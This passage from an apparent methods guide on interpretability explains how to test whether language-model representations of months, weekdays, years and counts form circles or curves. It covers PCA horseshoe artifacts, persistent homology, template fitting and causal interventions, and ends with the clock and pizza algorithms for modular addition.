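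The years lie on the same horseshoe curve as the politicians. If the exponential falls by a factor of e over the full range of years, the formula of Karkada and colleagues gives frequencies of 3.67 and 6.39, the same numbers that Diaconis and colleagues found. We would therefore expect the years to form a U in a model that has learned only that nearby years appear in similar places, even if 1900 has no particular resemblance to 1999.

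The months differ from the years only because December and January occur together in text as other neighbouring months do. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) illustrates the explanation with January and February, which occur together about as often as November and December. That regularity would also hold on an open line, where it would give an arch. To close the loop, December and January must occur together just as often. The paper also extends the theory to symmetries other than a repeating year. In Bach's chorales, transposing both chords of a pair or turning both upside down has little effect on how often they occur together, and this symmetry accounts for 82 per cent of the co-occurrence structure. The chords therefore have a different geometry from the months.

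Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the months' circle depends on sentences that mention two months. They set the excess co-occurrence of every pair of months to zero and rebuilt the vectors with 1,000 numbers each, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left May out when choosing the axes, because the word has another meaning.) The circle survives because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". The time of year therefore affects a large part of the co-occurrence table, and removing the entries for pairs of months barely changes its main eigenvectors. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. This is good evidence that the circle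 reflects a variable that is itself circular, rather than being a by-product of how the months are listed.

The proofs apply to models with one vector per word, while the support for large language models is empirical. The predicted curves resemble those in the small model Gemma 2 2B, with some departures. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so years that end alike, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar representations. A repeating pattern in its years may therefore come from the decimal system rather than history. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that the statistics there no longer depend only on the interval between years. A researcher can learn more about what the vectors encode from kinks like these than from the overall bend, which any smooth sequence would have.

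Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain the bends as useful for computation. Much of what a network computes from a representation starts with a linear projection. If a quantity z lay on a straight line, a projection could give only a multiple of z plus a constant. If the line curves through further dimensions, other projections can give z² or z³. They found loops for colour names and calendar dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and a winding curve for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. They checked the order of the years without flattening the curve by linking each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measuring distances from 1900 along those links. The rank correlation with the true order was above 0.99.

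The two accounts are compatible, since a network could inherit a curve from text and then use it. But they make different assumptions about nearby items. Modell and colleagues assume that similarity falls smoothly with the square of the separation, so doubling a small gap should quadruple the squared distance. Under the exponential rule, the squared distance should only double, because each step goes in a largely new direction. One could test which assumption is more accurate at that scale by comparing the squared distance between years one apart with that between years two apart, after correcting both for noise.

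### A count on a rippled curve

A model can also represent an ordered quantity on a curve when that quantity never appears as a word in the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To break a line in the right place, the model has to track how many characters the line contains, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the token lengths and represents the running count on a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Plotting a third component reveals extra bends in the curve, called *ripples*.

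A character count doesn't wrap round, but another of their findings explains why its curve should ripple: different features in a family are active on different stretches of the curve. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* followed up the study in openly available models and also found features whose activity rises to a peak and then falls as the position in the line changes.

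If these hills were equally wide and evenly spaced, close counts would activate many of the same features and distant ones few, so the dot product of two counts would depend only on the difference between them. By the argument for the horseshoe, the components would then be waves. The two slowest would form an arch, and the faster ones would add the ripples, which Karkada and colleagues likewise identify as higher harmonics. This account is only rough, because real hills need not be equally wide.

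### Bends in the plot and bends in the representations

PCA projects a straight line to a straight line, so an arch in a PCA plot means that the representations do bend. The plot can still mislead, because it shows only the two slowest waves. In the chain of twelve perpendicular steps, the path turns through a right angle at every item, but the plot leaves out 23 per cent of the spread and shows a smooth arch.

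Other methods can bend a straight line. The four seasons on the line template have MDS eigenvalues of 5, 0 and 0. Replacing each distance d with 1 − e^(−d) before running MDS changes these to 0.54, 0.25 and 0.11. The second axis then accounts for 28 per cent of the spread, and the items form an arch, with the two outer items on one side of that axis and the two inner items on the other. The arch comes entirely from the analysis. As Diaconis and colleagues note, MDS would have recovered the line from the exact distances.

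A learned linear map can nearly close an arch into a ring. For labels x spread evenly from 0 to 1, the circle template has coordinates cos(2πx) and sin(2πx). The first three components of an open sequence are cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). The second is the template's cosine, and a weighted sum of the first and third reproduces 98 per cent of the variance of its sine. A linear map from these three components can therefore reproduce 99 per cent of the variance of a full circle, leaving a gap of 0.68 between the two ends on a circle of diameter 2.

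Noise makes this harder, since the third component is weak. A high score for the circle under SMDS doesn't rule out an open sequence, which is another reason for caution about the dates that Tiblias and colleagues studied. The word statistics and direct measurements of the distance between December and January are stronger evidence that the months form a ring.

### Checks for a false ring

The simplest check is to compare the gap between the first and last items with the gaps between neighbours, in the full space, without a learned map. On a ring of twelve evenly spaced items, the two are equal. On an open line of twelve items where squared distance is proportional to the number of steps, the first and last items are 3.3 times as far apart as neighbours. The ratio is smaller when similarity fades quickly, and is only 1.3 if the items' dot products fall by a factor of e over a tenth of the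 line. In that case it helps to rank all the distances, because the gap between first and last should be among the smallest on a ring and among the largest on a line.

Comparing the two leading eigenvalues is less reliable. They are equal for a perfect ring and differ by a factor of 3.9 for the open line of twelve steps, but a ring squashed into an oval also has unequal eigenvalues. Equal eigenvalues can also occur without a loop. The theory for the two parties in Congress predicts an equal pair because each party has its own arch, and in the voting data the second and third eigenvalues were close, at 0.0076 and 0.0063. A researcher should therefore also look at the components. In a ring, both components of a pair complete the same number of waves over the sequence of labels.

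Removing labels from one end and repeating the analysis distinguishes a horseshoe from a bend at particular items. If twelve items lie on an open line, the arch turns between the sixth and the seventh. When the first four are removed, the remaining eight form a new arch that turns between the eighth and the ninth. If the representations changed direction at a particular item, the turn would stay where it was. If the items lie on a ring, the remaining ones keep their places on the circle, leaving a gap where the others were removed. Karkada and colleagues report that the shape of their curve for the years 1700 to 2020 hardly depends on which years they choose as the ends, as expected for a horseshoe.

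The most general check is a simulation with matched smoothness. The researcher estimates how quickly similarity falls as items get farther apart in the real data, generates many sets of artificial representations whose similarity falls at the same rate along an open line, and runs the same analysis on each set. The simulations should also match the real data in number of items, number of sentences and amount of noise. If these open sequences often score as well on the circle template as the real data, the score is no evidence of a ring. Shuffling the labels can't replace this control because it destroys the order as well as the ring, so an open sequence will also beat its shuffled version by a wide margin.

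### Clusters made by the plot

The plotting methods t-SNE and UMAP often produce clusters where PCA produces arches. Both arrange points on a plane so that near neighbours in the full space stay close together, but they give little weight to distances between distant points. The size of a cluster and the space between clusters therefore mean little. Either method can break a continuous curve into separate clusters, particularly when set to consider few neighbours. Before reporting clusters of months or durations, a researcher should vary that setting and the random starting positions, run the method on simulated points from one continuous cloud, and check that the gaps also appear in the full-space distances.

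Linear plots can also create clusters if they use the labels. Cardini warns of this in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, which examines between-group PCA, a method that chooses its axes from the group averages. For example, suppose two groups of ten vectors come from the same source, and each vector is made of 1,000 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The group averages will be about 14 units apart by chance, because small differences add up over 1,000 dimensions. The vectors in each group scatter by only about 1 unit along the line that joins the averages, so the plot shows two tight, widely separated clusters. New vectors from the same source, not used to choose the axis, would all fall together in the middle.

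## Checking for loops and separate pieces without a template

The result of a template test depends on which shapes are listed, how the labels are numbered and how flexible the map is. *Persistent homology* doesn't depend on any of these. It uses a table of distances between points to find how many separate pieces the points form and whether they surround any holes. But it discards most of the geometry, so it can't tell a circle from an oval or a crumpled ring.

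### Raising the threshold

Earlier, we linked seasons that were closer than a fixed threshold, and the result depended on the threshold. Persistent homology raises the threshold from zero and records when each feature appears and disappears. At first, every point is a separate piece. A link joins two points when the threshold reaches the distance between them, merging their pieces if they were separate. When three points are all linked, the triangle between them fills in. A closed chain of links counts as a loop until filled triangles cover it. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, call the threshold at which a loop appears its birth, the threshold at which it disappears its death, and the difference between them its *persistence*.

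Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. At a threshold of 0.52, every month links to its neighbours, so the twelve pieces merge into one and a loop appears. Higher thresholds add triangles around the rim, but the middle stays open. At 1.73, months four apart are linked, so January, May and September form a triangle that spans the middle, and the loop disappears.

| Evenly spaced items | Loop appears | Loop fills in | Ratio |
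|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seasons | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 7 weekdays | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| 12 months | 0.52 | 1.73 | 3.35 |
| 365 dates | 0.017 | 1.73 | 101 |

The ratio shows how clearly the loop stands out, and with few labels it is small even for a perfect circle. For four points in flat space it can't exceed 1.41, because the squares of a quadrilateral's diagonals never add up to more than the squares of its sides. Four points also often form a loop by chance. If the six distances between the seasons were ranked at random, a loop would appear one time in five, and a loop in calendar order one time in fifteen. Even a loop in calendar order is therefore not significant at the usual 5 per cent level unless its ratio is also unusually large.

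Persistent homology doesn't use the labels, so the researcher has to check separately that the items are in the right order around the loop. Gupta and colleagues did such a check for weekdays, without using persistent homology. They looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids and found that it always followed the calendar. There are 360 possible tours, so this is much stronger evidence of a cyclic order than the existence of a loop alone.

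### Lines, trees and clusters

The table below applies the procedure to the ideal distances between the four seasons.

| Shape | Thresholds at which pieces merge | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| Tree | 2, 2, 4 | None |
| Equidistant clusters | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| Circle by chord | 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41 to 2 |
| Circle by steps | 1, 1, 1 | 1 to 2 |

The line and the clusters give the same result because each season has only one point. Finding clusters requires many sentences per season. Four tight clusters then stay as four pieces over a wide range of thresholds, while points spread along a line join into a single piece at a low threshold.

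A tree of any size never produces a loop. Four items form a loop only if both diagonals are longer than all four sides, which can't happen if the distances pass the four-point test for trees. This test can't distinguish a tree from a line, because both form one piece with no holes. The tree of seasons merges in two stages, but so do four points at positions 0, 2, 6 and 8 on a straight line. If there are enough points near a suspected fork, a researcher can remove them and count the remaining pieces, since a line breaks into two and a three-way fork into three.

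Persistent homology can also help with the horseshoes from the last section. If the distance between items always grows with their separation in the sequence, the links appear in the same order as on a straight line, so the full space has no loop. A plot of the first two components can still have one. For example, when similarity falls by a factor of e over a tenth of the sequence, the horseshoe in the plot has a loop with a ratio of about 1.6. Running persistent homology only on the plot would therefore find a loop that doesn't exist in the full space.

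### Judging whether a loop is real

Random points also form loops, but most persist only briefly. *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (2013) separates these from lasting loops by estimating how far the recorded births and deaths could be from those of the underlying shape. A loop counts as real if its persistence is more than twice that margin. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) warns that margins derived from general stability results are often too wide, so real loops may fail the test. Resampling the points can give narrower margins in some settings.

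The same reasoning applies to separate pieces. In *Vietoris-Rips Persistent Homology* (2019), 500 points on a circle of radius 1 merged into a single piece at a threshold of 0.059. The last merge came at this threshold or higher in 99 per cent of 1,000 simulated records of merging, so there was no evidence of a second piece.

*On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) recommends measuring a loop by the ratio of death to birth rather than the difference, because the ratio doesn't change when the whole cloud is enlarged. It also conjectures that the ratios of noise loops in large samples follow the same distribution whatever the source of the points. *Beyond Signal and Noise* (2023) uses this conjecture to give each loop a p-value of e^(−e^x), where x is a transformed version of its ratio. A single loop is significant at the 5 per cent level if x exceeds 1.10, and testing many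 loops requires a higher threshold. The conjectures were not fully proved when *Poisson approximation of large-lifetime cycles* (2024) reviewed them.

This method works better with thousands of sentences than with twelve centroids, which form too few loops to show the loops that noise typically produces. *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles* (2026) studies, for a closely related construction, the largest ratio that chance alone produces and the minimum number of points needed to form a loop with a given ratio.

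A simpler control for centroids is to shuffle the month labels among the sentences, compute new centroids, and record the largest ratio among them, repeating this many times. The shuffle has to come before the averaging because relabelling the finished centroids wouldn't change the distances between them. This control doesn't rule out a loop caused by something else, such as the time of day, so the researcher still has to check the order of the labels.

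### Noise, outliers and gaps

In the earlier example, the rest of the sentence put any two months a further 10 units apart. The loop would then last only from a distance of 10.01 to 10.15, and the ratio of the second distance to the first would fall from 3.35 to 1.01, although the ring is unchanged. Averaging 100 sentences per month would raise the ratio to 1.78.

Damrich and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, adding random noise to every coordinate. With ordinary distances, the method no longer detected the circle once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.2. Over 50 dimensions, that noise alone typically puts two points 2 units apart, which is the diameter of the circle. In a model with 4,096 numbers per representation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.022 would have the same effect if it were equally strong in every direction.

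In two dimensions, points inside the ring can make the loop harder to detect. A single point at the centre makes the loop of months fill in at 1 instead of 1.73, and it removes the loop of seasons altogether. Some prompts can produce points inside the ring. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that divide between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". When the sentence gave both days equal weight, the representation was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when it gave all the weight to one.

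Uneven sampling can also hide a loop, because the loop can't close until the threshold spans the widest gap. If July and August are missing, the loop of months appears at 1.41 and its ratio is only 1.22, and if June is missing too, no loop appears.

Damrich and colleagues instead link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure distance by random walks along the links. One such distance, *effective resistance*, treats the links as electrical wires, so two points are close if many routes connect them. A stray link across the ring therefore has little effect on it, but would create a shortcut for a shortest-path distance. Random-walk distances detected the noisy circle much more reliably than ordinary ones. They also did better on gene activity in single cells, where biology indicates how many loops to expect. In data on the malaria parasite, the standard distance missed the two expected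 loops. Effective resistance found both, and the third-longest-lasting loop lasted less than a tenth as long as the second.

However, the method needs densely sampled points, and some of the lasting loops in the cell data were probably not the real cycles. Damrich and colleagues therefore advise looking at which points make up each loop. Twelve centroids would have so few links between them that the number of neighbours chosen could determine the result.

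### Discarding only some of the distances

A researcher can also keep part of the distance information and compare tables as in RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte's *topological RSA* uses a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. Distances below l become 0, distances above u become 1, and a distance d between them becomes (d − l)/(u − l). For months on a ring measured in steps, with l = 1 and u = 3, neighbours get 0, months two steps apart get 0.5 and all other pairs get 1. Moving l and u closer together leaves little more than a list of neighbours. Setting l to zero and u to the largest distance keeps the relative distances unchanged.

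They illustrated this with 40 points along a figure of eight. They compared the original with three altered versions, in which they bent the figure, pulled the strands apart where they cross, or did both. Ordinary distances grouped the four versions mainly by whether they were bent. Shortest paths through neighbouring points grouped them mainly by whether they had one hole or two, because a crossing shortens the path between many pairs of points.

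The advantage was smaller on real data. Lin and Kriegeskorte used brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images, and tried to identify which of eight brain regions a table came from by comparing it with other people's tables. Versions that emphasised topology did about as well as versions that emphasised geometry (p = 0.43), and both did better than versions that kept only the closest neighbours. In a similar test on ten separately trained copies of an image-recognition network, the versions that emphasised geometry did better once the added noise was strong.

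Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological measures shouldn't generally replace ordinary distances. Their results suggest that much of the detail in a distance table is redundant for telling regions or layers apart, but that the detail helps when measurements are noisy. Topological measures are easier to justify when the hypothesis is topological. For example, many different distance tables are compatible with "the months form some kind of ring", but an ordinary RSA template specifies only one. Researchers should fix the thresholds l and u in advance, or report every setting they tried and correct for the number tried.

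### Loops in trained networks

The clearest results come from small networks trained on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) gave networks all 3,481 pairs of numbers on a 59-position clock. They compared four designs with one, two or three layers, training 100 networks of each kind from different random starts. Within each network, they grouped neurons that respond at the same frequency and applied persistent homology to each group's activity.

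They counted pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has one piece, with no loops or hollows, and a circle has one piece and one loop. A *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut, has one piece, two loops and one hollow. Each of the two input numbers starts as a point on a circle. Keeping the two points in separate coordinates gives a torus, while adding their coordinates gives a disc, because the sum of two arrows of length 1 can have any length from 0 to 2.

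In the first layer, the design that keeps the inputs separate produced a torus, and the other three mostly produced discs. In the next layer, the torus became a circle, and the other three designs produced a disc or a circle. Two of those three had been claimed to use different algorithms, and their similar shapes count against that claim.

These conditions suit the method, because the researchers can list every input and each circle has 59 evenly spaced points, enough for a ratio of about 16. But some networks' outputs still looked like discs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a small hole that persistent homology had missed in every such case they checked by hand. Failing to find a loop is therefore weaker evidence than finding a lasting one.

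For language models, the meaning of a loop depends on what the points represent. In *Hidden Holes* (2024), each point cloud contains a model's representations of the tokens in one sentence. *TIPS* (2026) uses the tokens of one question, with a separate cloud for each layer. A loop in such a cloud describes how the token representations from one text are arranged, so it is not evidence that months or weekdays form a ring.

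*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) instead uses one point per prompt. At successive stages of training, it records the last token's representation at five layers for 250 prompts per condition, then draws 64 samples of 160 points from each resulting point cloud. It summarises the result in 41 numbers, of which 19 describe pieces, 21 describe loops and one compares how many there are of each. This design can detect that a cloud's topology has changed, but it doesn't test for a named shape. The samples are also far from independent, since two from the same cloud share about 102 prompts on average.

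### Before or after a template

Persistent homology is most useful before template fitting when there are many points, the noise is modest and the researcher doubts that the list of candidate shapes is complete. A loop that persists across a wide range of scales would show that the list should include a closed shape, and two such loops with a hollow would suggest adding a torus. When there are only a few labels, or the shape occupies only a few directions of a large space, it is better to find the shape's directions before computing persistent homology.

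The researcher can then project held-out sentences and look for pieces and gaps. A loop found after SMDS is not independent evidence, because the projection may have created it. For example, SMDS can arrange twelve equidistant clusters in a ring, and persistent homology would then find a loop with a ratio of 3.35. It is safer to project onto directions chosen from the centroids without using the order of the months.

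The circle template may fit well even when persistent homology finds no loop in the full space. Noise, gaps or too few labels may have hidden a ring, or the learned map may have joined the ends of an open sequence. Averaging over more sentences helps to tell these explanations apart because it reduces noise. If the months form a ring, a loop should then appear, but an open sequence should still have none.

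If persistent homology finds a loop but the line template fits best, the loop may reflect a variable other than the one being tested. Colouring the points on the loop by month, hour and sentence type would show which of these changes steadily around it.

The same points can form both separate pieces and a loop. Seven tight clusters evenly spaced around a circle form seven pieces at low thresholds and a loop once neighbouring clusters join. Engels and colleagues described weekdays as clusters at the corners of a heptagon. They then tried to fill the gaps with phrases such as "very late on Monday", which moved the points towards the next day. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the points about as far as the clock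 times did.

How the researcher handles context also affects whether the separate pieces are visible. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that points for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring weekdays were 0.90 apart. They then put each of the seven weekdays into every excerpt and subtracted the excerpt's average. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clusters emerged. Persistent homology on the original points could easily have found one continuous piece, because the surrounding text had obscured the gaps between weekdays.

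## Testing whether the network uses the shape

A template can fit a network's representations closely even if the network never uses the shape. A good fit shows that a researcher can recover the label from the representation with a linear map, but the network's later layers may extract the label differently or not use it. For example, Engels and colleagues found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2, but when they asked it to count forward from a given day or month, it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right. Guessing would give about 7 and 12.

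Researchers run *interventions* to test whether the network uses the shape. They change a representation partway through the network's computation, run the remaining layers on the changed version, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Some interventions give stronger evidence than others.

| Intervention | What a change in the answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | This layer and token carry the information | Which directions carry it, and in what shape |
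| Add noise to a few directions | The network needs something in those directions | How the items are arranged there |
| Write in a template's position for another item | Those directions are enough to change the answer | Whether the network treats the items as points on a curve or as separate symbols |
| Move step by step from one item to another | How the output changes between items | Whether the path matters or only the items along it |
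| Write in a template's prediction for an item left out of the fit | The template's arrangement matches what the network reads | What the network computes from it |

### Finding circles without labels

Engels and colleagues first searched for shapes without using labels. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild each representation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many directions, each similar to its neighbours, so grouping similar directions should put the whole circle in one cluster.

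Researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 directions from layer 8 to its two closest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then rebuilt the representations using one cluster at a time and inspected about 500 plots for GPT-2 and 2,000 for Mistral. In GPT-2, they found circles of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years. In Mistral, they found circles of weekdays and months, with the word "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape resembled a cone.

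They also wanted to know whether such a feature could be split into one-dimensional parts, so they wrote a test for each of the two ways this could happen.

- A *separable* feature consists of independent parts, such as latitude and longitude. The test rotates the axes and calculates the *mutual information* between them, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. If some rotation brings this close to zero, the feature is separable.
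- A *mixture* consists of parts that don't occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. The test looks for a narrow strip that contains as many points as possible. Its half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. If one strip contains most of the points, the feature is probably a mixture.

Engels and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by combining the two scores. The weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Another way of combining the scores moved the months to 105th.

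These tests can't show that a circle is continuous. A strip can contain at most 22 per cent of the points on an evenly filled circle. If the points form seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon, the maximum is still only 29 per cent, so seven separate states could pass as a feature that can't be split. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical, so the tests don't show whether the model uses the circles.

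### Writing a new day into the circle

One experiment on whether language models use the shape gives them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

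They then trained a circular probe on the five leading principal components at the token of the starting day or month. While the model processed a prompt about Monday, they replaced Monday's representation with

x* = x̄ + Q⁺(c − Qx̄)

Here x̄ is the average representation over all the prompts, Q is the projection onto the plane of the circle, and Q⁺ converts a position on that plane back into a full representation. The vector c is the ideal position of another day. If that day is Friday and the model reads the day from this plane, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Sunday.

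Because c comes from the formula for a circle, nothing from a real representation of Friday enters the model. The replacement also sets everything outside the plane to its average, which removes any other trace of Monday at that token. Engels and colleagues ran 294 such replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In each, they subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a negative result means the model scored the new answer higher.

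They compared the method with three baselines: replacing the whole layer with its values for the other day, replacing only the five leading components, and replacing the whole layer with its average over the task. In early layers, writing in the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer with its values for the other day, and usually better than replacing the five components. The comparison with the five components is not quite fair, because that baseline left the rest of the representation unchanged, which may still have contained the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month to the final token.

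A probe trained on labels might find directions that predict the labels but that the model doesn't use. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral using the plane from the sparse autoencoder. At layer 8, the average result was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe's plane. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect (0.029). So the result doesn't depend on choosing a plane to fit the task, although they still used labels to place the days on the autoencoder's plane.

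This is good evidence that the plane contains enough information for the model to identify the starting day. It is weaker evidence for a circle, because the model may treat the seven positions as seven unrelated symbols. Engels and colleagues examined this by setting the position in the plane to each of 2,100 points on a grid of angles and distances from the centre. They concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. But seven separate detectors, each responding most strongly to its own direction, would also divide the plane into seven wedges. The grid results therefore support an arrangement by angle but do not show that the model represents anything between two days.

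### Adding noise to the fitted directions

Setting a representation's position along a few directions shows that those directions are enough to change the answer. Adding noise along them tests whether the model depends on them when it answers normally. Tiblias and colleagues used SMDS to find the directions that best fitted a template. They then added random noise along those directions in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at the last token of the date or time. They chose the three tasks on which a model had been most accurate: who acted first, who acted in a given season, and who acted in a given part of the day.

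Accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased, even when only two dimensions were noisy. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise in the whole space did the most damage. The noise also disrupted the arrangement of the dates at later tokens, though later layers still formed a rough version of it. Adding noise in later layers had less effect, perhaps because the model had already copied the information elsewhere.

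The random subspaces are a lenient baseline. If the noise has the same variance in each dimension, a random 100-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space puts only about 3 per cent of that variance along any particular direction. We would therefore expect little damage even if the model depended heavily on two directions somewhere in the space. The comparison shows that the fitted directions matter more than typical ones. A stricter baseline would add equally large noise to directions with a large spread, or to directions fitted to shuffled labels. We have to measure the size of the noise in the network's own units, because converting it from the template's coordinates can enlarge or shrink it.

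None of this shows that the network uses a circle in particular. In the toy network from the fitting example, the seasons lie on the plane of the first two numbers. The circle and semicircle templates would both use that plane, so adding noise to it would reduce accuracy whichever template was used to find it. Noise would also reduce accuracy if the plane held four clusters, because it scrambles any arrangement. A more informative test would compare noise along the ring with equally large noise across it. If the network uses only the angle, moving points along the ring should reduce accuracy more than moving them towards or away from the centre.

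Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether a closer fit to a template was associated with more accurate answers. Among the three instruction-tuned Llama models, which performed above chance, they found a rank correlation of 0.513 between fit and accuracy (p = 0.017). For the three models in their main analysis, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the correlation was −0.034. They suggest that most models organise the information but that some do not use it well when answering.

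The positive correlation is weak evidence for that explanation. Its p-value corresponds to only 21 model-task pairs, and fit scores for different tasks aren't comparable, because four well-separated groups fit almost any template. A more direct test would include the prompts that the model answered incorrectly and compare them with those it answered correctly on the same task. If the model uses the circle, it should make more mistakes on dates that lie far from their proper place on the circle.

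### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the space between items. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They grouped the representations at layer 28 by the correct answer, averaged each group, and drew a smooth curve through the averages in the known order.

They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour in the same way. Each question produces a list of probabilities for the possible answers, with one extra entry for everything else. Before fitting the curve, they averaged the lists that shared a correct answer and took the square root of each probability so that ordinary distances became meaningful. The weekday probabilities formed a loop, because the model gave most of the probability to the correct day and most of the rest to its neighbours.

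For every pair of items, they moved the representation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, either straight across or along the curve. In all four tasks, as in the earlier weekday example, only the curved route took the answers through the items in order. The table shows how far the probabilities strayed from the behaviour curve along each route, with lower values meaning more natural answers. It also gives the correlation between distances in the representations and distances along the behaviour curve.

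| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The departures were on average 2.8 times as large on the straight route. The curve is therefore the better route for moving a model's answer smoothly from Monday to Thursday. But the curve passes through the centroids of Tuesday and Wednesday, so it would produce those answers in order even if the weekdays were seven unrelated clusters. A useful control would be a chain of straight segments joining each day's centroid to the next. If the chain worked as well as the smooth curve, the result would depend on passing through the intermediate days, not on the curve's shape between them.

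The high correlations have a similar explanation. If the seven days were evenly spaced along the curve in both spaces, the distance along each curve would be proportional to the number of days between two items, and the correlation would be perfect. Straight-line distances tell us more about the shape. For twelve evenly spaced months on a flat circle, they would correlate at 0.97 with the number of steps around it. The observed 0.53 suggests that the months at this layer don't form a flat, regular ring, or that the steps between them in the model's behaviour are uneven.

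A test in the opposite direction is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour curve, then searched for representations that would produce the probabilities along it. The search used the 32 leading components and was not constrained to stay near the representation curve. For weekdays, the result matched the path along the representation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The other tasks showed the same pattern, though the R² for ages was only 0.47.

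They found similar results when the model had to learn the arrangement from the prompt rather than from its training text. They placed arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid and showed the model a random walk between neighbouring words. Moving a representation along one dimension of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in that dimension and had little effect on the other.

All these experiments changed representations of the answer in a late layer. A curve of answers can control the output even if the model calculated the answer some other way. Wurgaft and colleagues leave the intermediate quantities that a model calculates for future work.

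### Two algorithms on one circle

Two networks can represent numbers on the same circle and still add them differently. The best-known example is small networks trained on modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) compares two algorithms for this task. Both first place each number a at an angle ka on a circle, where k is the angle between consecutive numbers. On a 12-hour clock, k is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180.

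The *clock* algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles. Since 240 + 180 = 420, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, the answer is 2. A network can add angles by multiplying coordinates, as in

cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

Each candidate answer c then gets a score of cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees, at 0.87 of the circle's radius. Doubling its angle also gives 420 degrees, and so the answer 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) writes the resulting score as

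|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are and is zero when they are opposite each other on the circle. For example, the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double, so every answer scores zero.

Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k. On a clock with 59 positions, 0 and 29 are almost opposite, and the first factor is only 0.03. On a circle where each number's angle is doubled, the two numbers are almost at the same point, and the factor is 0.999.

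A template fitted to the input numbers would find the same circle under both the clock and the pizza algorithms. Patching would not distinguish them either, because replacing 8 with 5 on the circle would make both give 5 + 6 = 11. Telling them apart requires checking whether the score depends on the difference between the numbers, or examining the shape after the network has combined the two inputs. At that point the clock puts every pair on the rim of a circle, while the pizza spreads the pairs across a disc.

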